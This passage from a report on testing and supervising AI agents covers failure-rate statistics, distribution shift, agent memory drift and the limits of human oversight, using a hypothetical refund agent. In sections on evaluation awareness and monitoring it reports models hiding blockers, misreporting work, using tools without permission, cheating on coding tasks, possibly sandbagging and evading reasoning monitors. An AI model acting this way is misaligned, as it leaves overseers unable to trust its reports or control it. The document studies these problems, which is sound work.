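where ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Even at a modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 770, and the bound rises to 0.4%. The shop would do better to spend the same effort on more claims and fewer versions of each.

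Pan and colleagues show the effect in real data. They analysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a driverless car on test left autonomous mode) reported by four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's disengagements per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month. If the events were independent, the fall would be nearly twice its standard error, which many people would accept as weak evidence of progress. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After a correction for this, the fall was only 1.3 times its standard error, too small to distinguish from no change. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI, of about 7% and 14% a month, were still distinguishable from no change after the correction.

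The same data show why a count of failures means little by itself. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, while Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars drove so much further that their rate was only 0.08 disengagements per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.59 for Zoox. Lists of AI incidents usually don't include an equivalent of mileage. Pan and colleagues note that no public collection of field records for AI agents links each failure to the number of tasks or tool calls attempted, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

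### Ways to need fewer trials

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new trials needed. Bayesian statistics combines new data with what people already had reason to believe, so the tester can count relevant past experience as n₀ clean trials. After n new clean trials, the bound on the error rate is roughly 3/(n₀ + n). Suppose the previous version of the refund agent handled 2,000 claims without an error. If the new version differs only in its greeting, 1,000 new clean claims would support an error rate below one in 1,000. If the shop also changed the underlying model, it might count each old claim as half a trial and would then need 2,000 new clean claims to support the same rate.

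Somebody has to choose that discount, and the choice can easily determine the result. An engineer who accepts a failure rate of one in a billion hours after 10,000 hours without a failure is relying on prior belief in place of almost all of the 3 billion hours of testing required. That belief may be sound if it comes from a mathematical proof about a small program, but for a large neural network it would be hard to say where it came from.

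Narrowing what the test has to show also helps. Kalra and Paddock's method requires only about 3.9 million miles for injuries, because drivers injure people about 70 times as often as they kill them. A car that causes few injuries probably causes few deaths too, but the smaller test doesn't prove it. The shop could similarly limit the agent to claims for damaged goods under $100 and test it only on those. The number of trials would stay the same, but a few thousand would cover this smaller range much more thoroughly.

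Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the conditions in which failures are most likely or most severe, as engineers do when they run a machine hot to wear it out sooner. Such tests find faults quickly, but turning the results into an overall failure rate requires knowing how common each condition is. If the agent fails on 10% of voucher claims, and vouchers make up 5% of all claims, they add 0.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If their share triples after Christmas, they add 1.5 points.

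### Which thresholds are testable today

The shop can test its 98% requirement now. If the agent makes no more than six mistakes on 600 claims, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below 2%. Requiring 150 claims without a mistake would be a cruder test, because an agent that errs on only 1% of claims, and so meets the requirement, would pass just 22% of the time.

Software can be tested against a limit of one failure in 1,000, because it can process thousands of test claims overnight. Knowing the right answers is harder. If the answer key is wrong on 1% of claims, which seems likely given that nearly half the airline tasks had errors, the test cannot establish a failure rate of 0.1% until people have checked the key.

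Consistency is testable too, if the rule states how many runs to use and sets a separate minimum for accuracy. Testers can also measure robustness to a specific list of changes, such as rephrased claims or a payment service that fails on 5% of calls. Nobody can test a requirement that an agent be robust to changes in general, because the result depends on which changes the tester thinks of.

Predictability becomes harder to measure as agents improve, because testing whether an agent can flag its own failures requires a sample of failures. To collect 100 failures from an agent that is right 98% of the time, the shop must run 5,000 claims. At 99.9%, it must run 100,000. Average calibration needs less data, but it doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the best average discrimination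 score on the tracker is 0.75.

Checking that leaks of bank details stay within the one-in-a-million limit would take 300 days without a leak, at 10,000 claims a day. The shop could generate 3 million artificial claims instead, but one program would write them all and could miss the same unusual case every time. Building an email system that sends a customer's details only to the address on that customer's order, and testing that restriction, would be quicker.

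The rule of three applies only when future cases resemble the test cases. It doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because an enemy can choose cases that differ from the tests. Testers can count how many known attacks a system resists and measure how long a skilled team takes to find a new one, but neither figure is an estimate of how often the system will fail in the next battle.

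## Do test results still hold in deployment?

Suppose the refund agent makes six mistakes on 600 test claims in November, which is just good enough for the shop's 98% requirement. The shop can rely on that result in January only if the January claims resemble the test claims, the agent is still the one the shop tested, and it treats real customers as it treated the test cases. Otherwise, the November result may be accurate but a poor guide to January.

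*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how armed forces justify this step from test to use. It divides the case for trusting a system into a claim about the system, the evidence for that claim, and an argument connecting the two. The shop wants to claim that the agent is right at least 98% of the time, and its evidence is the test. The argument is whatever reason it has to think that January will be like November. Richard and colleagues conclude that this argument is the weak part for AI agents. A developer can complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

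The team extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and identified the assumptions about the system under test that each practice depends on. They found eight assumptions and sorted them into four groups. For three of the groups, they derived ten "assurance claims" that testers would have to support before the old reasoning could apply to agents. They left the fourth group, on human supervisors, to later research.

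| Group | What established tests assume | What testers would have to show for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe in advance the system's behaviour, its inputs, and the tools and services it connects to | The agent has a bounded mission; testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen |
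| Stability | Repeated trials sample one steady process; old evidence stays current; the objective stays fixed | Testers can tell a real change from random variation, trace its cause, and get corrections to every part of the system in time |
| Composability | Tested parts behave in the same way once combined | Confidence in the parts extends to the whole; testers can observe what agents pass to each other, trace failures to their origin, and detect new abilities or goals |
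| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can intervene in time | Not assessed |

The review is based on documents and a dozen interviews. The team did not test any agents, but inferred from how agents work that these assumptions are less reliable for them. Classified programmes may also have better methods than the published ones.

### When the surroundings change

A model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did worse at another hospital than its developer had reported. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built the model with data from three health systems. The company reported that, when a patient with sepsis was compared with a patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 76% to 83% of the time. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then checked the model on about 38,000 stays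 at their own hospital and reported in 2021 that the figure was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

The patients, hospitals and years all differed, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. But under a rule that required 75%, the model would have been approved on the developer's figures and then fallen well short at the hospital in Michigan.

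A test score can also mislead because it depends on the mix of cases tested, even when the system is exactly as good at each kind of case as its developer believes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes an imaginary system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and whose developer promises 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure about 94% and approve the system, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure about 86% and reject it. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and on that mix the system's accuracy would be 90.7%.

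In general,

overall error rate = the sum, over all kinds of case, of w × e

where w is the share of cases of that kind and e is the error rate on them. The refund agent's weakness with vouchers has the same effect. If it gets 10% of voucher claims wrong and 0.5% of all others, its overall error rate is about 1% in November, when vouchers make up 5% of claims. At 20% in January, the rate is 2.4%, so the agent misses the requirement without having become worse at anything. The shop could have calculated this in November without running another test, provided it had recorded the results by kind of claim and had a good forecast of the January mix.

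Wiesbrock's method extends this calculation to a whole operating envelope. The tester starts with an ontology, a structured list of what the system may encounter, including the features of each thing and how they relate. In the worked example of obstacle detection for automatic trains, the ontology covers the weather, track, signals, road crossings, and nearby people and vehicles. The tester then adds probabilities to the ontology. Software can use these to draw test cases in the proportions expected in use, calculate how many are needed for a given quality target, or reweight old results.

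If each kind of case has a probability attached, people can measure coverage as the share of expected use that the tests reach. A plain checklist can't provide this, because it gives rare and common cases equal weight. Suppose 8% of January's claims come from people who received a present and never placed an order. If the November test included no such claims, it covers 92% of expected use. If the agent gets 2.4% of the covered claims wrong, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 10.2%, depending on how many of the present claims it gets wrong. A few hundred tests on present claims would narrow that range, while more tests on ordinary claims would hardly change it.

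Assigning the probabilities is difficult because features combine. Ten features with five possible values each give almost 10 million combinations, and nobody can look up a frequency for each. Wiesbrock therefore asks only for the probability of each value on its own and for rules about how features influence one another, such as the rule that summer is warmer than winter. Algorithms then calculate the probabilities of the combinations. The rules are needed because the separate probabilities don't determine the combined ones. If 20% of claims involve vouchers and 30% arrive through the shop's phone app, the share of all claims that do both could be anything from zero to 20%.

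The estimate will be wrong if the list of cases is incomplete or the forecast is inaccurate. Someone has to think of presents before assigning them 8%, so coverage of the listed cases can look complete when something important is missing. Richard and colleagues see a further obstacle in war. A car maker can state most driving conditions in advance, but an enemy will try to create conditions outside any published list. Similarly, if fraudsters discovered the refund agent's weakness with vouchers and sent thousands of voucher claims, its error rate would approach 10%. When an agent faces an opponent, the threshold should therefore apply to its error rate on the worst kind of case it accepts.

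### When the system changes

One hypothetical scenario in the review involves a planning assistant for a military campaign. Commanders give it an objective, and it proposes courses of action. It keeps its planning history between sessions, and it changes its priorities without waiting for an order when the weather or the enemy's position changes.

Each step of the assistant's planning builds on the last, so small variations accumulate, and two staffs who give it the same problem may get different plans even if neither makes a mistake. This conflicts with the repeatability that testers usually assume, in which repeated trials sample the same steady process, and it makes one good plan weak evidence that the next will be good. Errors also become more likely as tasks get longer. If each step has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error and the steps are independent, a 20-step task goes wrong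 2% of the time and a 200-step task 18% of the time. An agent that meets a 98% success threshold on 20-step tasks could therefore fall far below it on 200-step tasks.

Evidence currency is the assumption that a test result remains informative until somebody declares a change to the system. But the assistant's earlier proposals influence its later ones, so after a month it is working from a history that did not exist during the test. Objective stability is the assumption that the goal has not changed since the testers decided how to judge the system. If the assistant starts to put supplies ahead of reconnaissance, it may be responding to new intelligence or it may have misread the commander's intent, and its output can look the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of such drift but no standard one.

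The clearest threat to the validity of old test results is memory, which can change an agent's behaviour while its version number stays the same. Suppose the shop lets its refund agent keep notes. In November the agent records that a claim with a blurred photograph turned out to be false. After two more such claims in December, it turns the note into a general rule that blurred photographs indicate fraud. By January it is refusing refunds to honest customers whose old phones take blurred photographs, while the shop's records still list version 3.2, the version that passed the test.

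Richard and colleagues describe the same problem on a warship, where a system maintains the picture of nearby ships and aircraft from one watch to the next. The system passes on its own inferences and real observations without labeling which is which, so the officer who takes over cannot tell how much of the picture anyone has seen. Because the software hasn't changed, no procedure requires a new test.

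Erasing the memory would restore the tested system, but it would remove the ability that made the system useful. The team suggests keeping a frozen copy of the system as tested and running a sample of live cases through it. If the copy repeatedly pays claims that the working agent refuses, the shop has reason to suspect the notes. It can then delete only the note about photographs and see whether the refusals stop. The shop needs to run each version several times, because a single difference might be random.

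A system can also change when someone adds another model to it. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models that had each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the result can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary systems, but it shows that a system can be unsafe even if each model in it seems safe when tested alone.

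Faults in the computers that run a model can also make its answers worse. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Two other faults overlapped with it, and Anthropic said in September that its evaluations had not detected the decline users were reporting. The faults did not come from a new model version, so a rule requiring a test of each new version would not have applied.

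Even when a developer announces a new version, an average score may conceal what has changed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend and stays within its limits. It also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception". The company is investigating the causes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

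A change like this might not affect the refund agent's accuracy but still make it harder to control. When the order database is down, the old version might write that it could not check the purchase date. If the new version leaves this out, the clerk has no reason to double-check. In the earlier formula for harmful errors, the agent's failure rate p stays the same, but the share of errors the clerk catches, c, falls.

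Such a change would barely affect an average across many tests. Separate minimums of the kind Saparning proposes could reveal it, but only if one of the tests covered unreported obstacles.

### When the system recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and look for it partly in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, where it may discuss how somebody will grade it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to system card passages quoted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

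Suppose the refund agent recognises a share q of the test claims as tests and makes no mistakes on those. On the rest, its error rate is u. Then

measured error rate = (1 − q) × u

If real claims never look like tests, the agent's error rate in use is u. An agent that recognises 80% of test claims as tests, handles them correctly, and gets 5% of the others wrong will have a measured error rate of 1%. It passes the shop's test and then makes 500 mistakes a day on 10,000 real claims. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a million test claims would only measure the 1% more precisely.

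A steady test score can hide a rising error rate. Suppose a model makes no errors in tests it recognises. If its measured error rate stays at 1% while q, the share of tests it recognises, rises from 60% to 80%, its error rate in use doubles from 2.5% to 5%. Mowshowitz interprets the GPT-6.2 results similarly, expecting tests to become more misleading and treating similar scores as a sign of decline. That may be right, but the published finding doesn't establish it. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness, and a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

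Still, a clean result is much less reassuring when a model can tell it is being tested. The news site Transformer reported that Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra and concluded that its evaluation awareness was so high that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI conceded that if the model covertly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A note of 9 September in the card adds that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

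A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so counting its written remarks about tests gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises them. This minimum may become less informative with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

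Some models exploit tests as well as recognising them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks to estimate how long a task it could complete in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long people take. The model often broke the rules or used loopholes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement. A hypothetical rule imposing stricter controls on models above 40 hours would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol only if those attempts counted as successes.

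Thresholds remain useful even when an agent behaves differently in tests, because a failed test still counts against it. In tests of dangerous abilities, success is more informative than failure, because a model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, while one that fails may be unable to or may be holding back.

### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues argue that the public record cannot support a broad claim about an agent, such as that it is safe for command and control. They argue that developers could support several narrower claims as testing methods mature.

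The narrowest claim is that an agent works in one defined role and setting, such as handling claims for damaged goods under $100. The shop can turn away everything else, which makes the real cases more like the tested ones. The claim doesn't cover vouchers, so a January rush of vouchers cannot undermine it.

A second kind of claim concerns the steps an agent takes. The refund agent could pay the right amount after opening five other customers' records, and a test that checked only the payment would count this as a success. Testers can instead write conditions for the whole sequence, for example that the agent looks up the order before it pays and requests each payment once. Such conditions still apply when the agent words its messages differently on every run. Checking the steps by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use another language model as the judge, which also needs testing.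 The review cites an experiment in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, with its actions unchanged, raised a judge's rate of false positives by up to 90%.

Developers can also claim that software enforces certain rules when the agent acts, as the payment system does with the refund agent's caps. This claim is more likely than the others to remain true when the agent's memory or goals change, because it is about the software that checks the agent. It covers only rules that people can state precisely. A program can block a payment above $100, but "treat customers fairly" is too vague for it to check.

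Finally, testers can measure how much an agent varies between runs when its version, tools and starting memory are all the same. If the refund agent normally approves between 88% and 92% of a standard set of claims, a result of 80% signals a real change. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether 80% is unusual. The review cites an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. Seven of the designs reported improvements smaller than the random variation between runs.

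### Renewing the evidence

Supporters of thresholds can reply that nobody has to rely on an old test. A developer can release a system in stages, watch it in use and test it again after each change. Richard and colleagues also expect part of the evidence to come from deployment, which would make fielding a system a continuing decision.

Retesting has already stopped at least one release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled it after internal tests found more deception than in earlier models. The model followed instructions poorly, misreported what it had done, and used outside tools and services without asking permission. It would have been released under a policy that lets small updates inherit the previous version's approval. But OpenAI still released GPT-6.2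 Astra after finding that it omitted obstacles more often, so a new test leads to a decision only if somebody has settled which results are unacceptable.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. That improvement applies only to Codex with those instructions, so a shop that builds its own refund agent on GPT-6.2 Astra would have to write similar instructions and test them itself.

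OpenAI also tries to make tests resemble real use through what it calls deployment simulation. Researchers take a sample of real tasks that people gave an earlier model and have the new model respond instead. The mix of tasks therefore comes from real use, and the tasks contain fewer of the artificial details that might reveal to the model that it is being tested. In about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. At a rate of one in 400, a sample of that size would contain about 135 cases, and a fall to about 70 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

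The simulation also differs from real deployment, because OpenAI's employees are not typical customers and people tend to give a more capable model harder work. Tasks from last year's users would not have prepared the refund agent for a returns policy that the shop rewrote this week.

Staged release tests a system under real conditions while its errors can still do little harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A safety review must approve each move to the next stage. The shop could similarly give its agent 100 of the 10,000 daily claims. After 30 days without a mistake, the rule of three would support an error rate below one in 1,000, this time on real customers' claims. But the pilot can only sample conditions that occur while it is running, so a pilot in June would not test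 the agent on claims for unwanted Christmas presents.

After full release, monitoring has to find problems the pilot missed. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, and clerks check 100 of them at random and normally find one mistake. If the agent's error rate triples to 3%, finding three mistakes in one day would be weak evidence of the change, because clerks would find three or more on about one day in 12 even at the normal rate. Over a week they would expect to find 21 mistakes instead of seven, which would be hard to attribute to chance. By then the agent would have made about 1,400 more mistakes than usual.

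Slow changes are easier to miss. Some monitoring software keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, and Richard and colleagues warn that a gradual decline can become part of that baseline. If an alarm compares each week only with the one before, the error rate could rise from 1% to 6% within a year, a tenth of a percentage point a week, without setting it off. The team recommends also comparing the system with a fixed reference, such as the frozen copy.

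Monitoring is weakest against a system that hides what it is doing. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but found that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted by thezvi. OpenAI notes that the evidence for GPT-6 Astra comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so these results measure its ability to do so rather than its usual behavior.

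Rapid updates also make it hard to repeat a full test after every change. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, observe that armed forces buy equipment over decades, while the software and AI models it carries must change within days or hours. A method for certifying only the changed part would help, but their plan schedules a demonstration of it for 2027 to 2029. For now, a force that updates a weapon's model every week must either repeat its tests each time or argue that earlier results still apply.

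Renewed evidence is therefore strongest where mistakes are frequent, visible and reversible. The shop can find its 1,400 mistaken refunds, correct most of them and adjust the agent. But if the agent makes an irreversible mistake once in a million actions, such as deleting the order records, monitoring would probably show nothing unusual until the records were gone.

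## Can human supervision make up for an unreliable system?

Many rules are written on the assumption that a less reliable system is acceptable if a person supervises it. By the error relation, a shop can tolerate five times as many mistakes from its refund agent if a clerk catches 80% of them. But the shop can count on this only if the clerk does catch 80%, and keeps doing so as the agent gets better or worse. Research on pilots, plant operators and programmers gives reasons to doubt both conditions.

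### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over a plant, to get a feel for the process. Someone who only watches an automated plant lacks that feel, and has to act quickly on very little information when an alarm sounds. Richard and colleagues point out that AI agents make this understanding harder to maintain because they are opaque, adapt as they work and delegate tasks to other agents. A clerk who learned in November that the refund agent often mishandles vouchers may not know in January that it has started rejecting blurred photographs.

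The supervisor also needs time to react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures between people and agents, and in 60 of them nobody intervened in time. Some agents finished before anyone could react, and others never paused for approval. In 42 cases, the intervention or the handoff to a person went wrong. These counts come from known incidents, so they don't show how often supervision fails overall.

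A clerk with too many claims or other work to do will check each claim less carefully. A clerk who notices a mistake must also have the power to stop it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, warns that intervention offers little protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. The system also needs a safe state to go to when someone intervenes. A stop button may not help if a robot is balancing or carrying a load, because stopping suddenly can injure someone.

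### Watching a system that rarely fails

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the work they are least suited to. Engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask that operator to watch the machine and handle the tasks they could not automate. The operator's skills fade without practice, but taking over from a failing system requires more skill than usual. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

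Watching is itself difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A clerk reading refund claims is more active than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly, but approving hundreds of correct refunds in a row is similar work.

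Psychologists call the resulting lack of checking "complacency." "Automation bias" is the tendency to defer to a system instead of looking for independent evidence. A clerk with this bias might pay a false claim because the agent raised no alert, or refuse an honest one because the agent called it fraud, even though the photograph clearly shows a broken kettle. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey as evidence that experts are susceptible too, and that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The shop therefore can't expect to solve the problem by telling its clerks to be careful.

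A 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It measured how consistently results rose or fell as automation increased, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| As the degree of automation rises | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance when people must take over after a breakdown | −0.34 |
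| Workload as people report it | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while it worked, but left people worse at taking over when it failed. This trade-off was stronger when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with performance in normal operation and −0.90 with performance when taking over. However, only two of the six measured how well people took over, and most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but the −0.90 is too uncertain to base a rule on.

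The result is a reason for the shop to use an agent that finds the order, the photograph and the relevant policy but leaves the decision to the clerk, at least for some claims. The clerk would then stay in practice, but the shop would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agent.

### Watching a system that often fails

An unreliable system can make its supervisor perform worse, even though it doesn't bore them. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 20 earlier studies of diagnostic aids, such as alarms. People did worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below roughly 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and suggests this may happen because people keep depending on a poor aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

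The 70% figure would make a bad pass mark for AI systems, because it is the level at which an aid stops doing harm, on average, in tasks that people could also do alone. An aid above it may still be far from good enough for the job. Reliability can also mislead when faults are rare. If something is wrong in only 1% of cases, an alarm that never sounds is right 99% of the time.

Failures also use up the supervisor's time. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 claims a day and gets 1% wrong, and a clerk needs five minutes to correct each mistake. Correcting 80 of the 100 mistakes takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which fits into an eight-hour day. If the failure rate rises to 3%, there are 300 mistakes, but the clerk has time to correct at most 96. Even if the clerk notices every mistake, 204 go uncorrected. The earlier calculation gave only 60 because it assumed that the catch rate would stay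 at 80%.

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one and 29.6% for the other. On 10,000 claims a day, that difference would mean 960 extra reviews, which would require two more clerks at a minute per claim.

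### Why halving the failures may not halve the harm

In the error relation, N × p × (1 − c), the catch rate c therefore depends on the failure rate p. The clerk runs out of time when p is high and stops looking closely when it is low. The table uses invented catch rates to show how this can affect 10,000 claims a day.

| Failure rate | Mistakes | Catch rate | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
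| 3% | 300 | 32% | 204 |
| 1% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 0.5%, clerk equally attentive | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 0.5%, clerk less attentive | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.1%, clerk barely attentive | 10 | 20% | 8 |

Halving the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% halves the harm only if the clerk stays equally attentive. If the share of mistakes the clerk catches falls from 80% to 60%, the share missed doubles, and customers are no better off. The better the clerk was at catching mistakes, the smaller the lapse that cancels the improvement. For a clerk who catches 95%, a fall to 90% is enough.

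The last row shows that complacency is not an argument against making systems more reliable. An agent that rarely errs does little harm even with an inattentive clerk, provided its errors are ordinary.

Rare, costly errors may not become less frequent when the agent gets better at refunds. In the earlier example, the clerk caught 80% of both kinds of error. The overpayments the clerk missed cost the shop $400 a day, and the missed leaks of bank details, though much rarer, cost $1,000. Suppose an update halves the overpayments but leaves the leaks unchanged, and the clerk relaxes and catches only 60% of each. Missed overpayments still cost $400 a day, but missed leaks now cost $2,000, so the shop loses $1,000 a day more even though the agent makes about half as many mistakes.

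### When an update makes the team worse

An update can also leave the supervisor looking for the wrong mistakes. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who make decisions with advice from an AI system and learn from experience when to trust it. They found that updating the system to a more accurate version could make the person and system perform worse together, because the system no longer behaved as people expected.

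Suppose the refund agent gets 200 of its 10,000 daily claims wrong, all of them among the 500 that involve vouchers. The clerk has learned this, so she checks every voucher claim and catches 90% of the mistakes, and 20 get through. The supplier then releases a version that makes only 100 mistakes a day. Twenty involve vouchers, and the other 80 are scattered among the 9,500 claims that the clerk has learned to trust. She catches 18 of the voucher mistakes and none of the others, so 82 now get through, about four times as many as before, even though the agent's accuracy has risen from 98% to 99%.

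Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The shop's update scores 99.2%, because the new version is wrong on only 80 of the 9,800 claims the old one got right. A high score is therefore not enough if the new mistakes are in claims that nobody checks.

The team also tested standard training methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that they didn't produce compatible updates. It proposes penalising new errors during retraining, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. A shop that buys its model from a supplier can't retrain it, but it can run both versions on the same past claims and show the clerk every case that only the new version gets wrong. The clerk would need some time to adjust, and until then the shop should not assume that the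 clerk will catch errors at the old rate.

### How people supervise AI agents

Much of the classic evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms, and it may not apply to people who supervise AI agents. This matters because many deployed systems depend on those people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites MAP, a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, which found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

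In the most direct test, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, defective code that visibly failed automatic checks, or defective code that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they did.

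These participants kept working, but some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Logs of a supervisor's activity can therefore look normal while the supervision is failing. In the team's earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one described complacency this way: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

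Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants supervised the agent on three errands. If runs that hit time limits or technical faults are excluded, person and agent together got the price of annual aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in 5 of 10, and a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9. The participant with the wrong pizza order believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained two.

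The team then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old interface were. Groups of 12 are too small for precise estimates, but the result is a reason not to treat a supervisor's confidence, or a clearer display, as evidence that the supervisor catches more errors.

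People may also supervise one part of an agent's work and neglect another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Actions such as running commands and reading files can delete data or expose secrets without leaving a trace in the code. A developer who catches most bad code may therefore miss most commands like the one that erased the PocketOS database.

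Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This doesn't show that the knowledge made them careless, since heavy users may hear about more incidents, but any caution it prompted was evidently too weak to reverse the pattern. Wu and colleagues also found that how much autonomy developers granted varied more from person to person than from one activity to another. A rule based on a single catch rate for all human reviewers would therefore be wrong for many of them.

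The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and approving without a close look can be sensible when a command is harmless. Usage records cited by Wu and colleagues show that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed, but the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they catch more mistakes that way.

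Many developers seem to want selective supervision. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred to check in at key milestones and two more only when something risky or unexpected happened. But 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, which a milestone check is likely to miss. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also supervise agents before the work starts, while configuring them and planning tasks. A catch rate that covers only the final approval leaves out mistakes that a developer prevented by setting the task well.

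### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having a person approve everything. Others stress that officials can overrule the algorithm. The rest require "meaningful" oversight but set no standard for recognising it.

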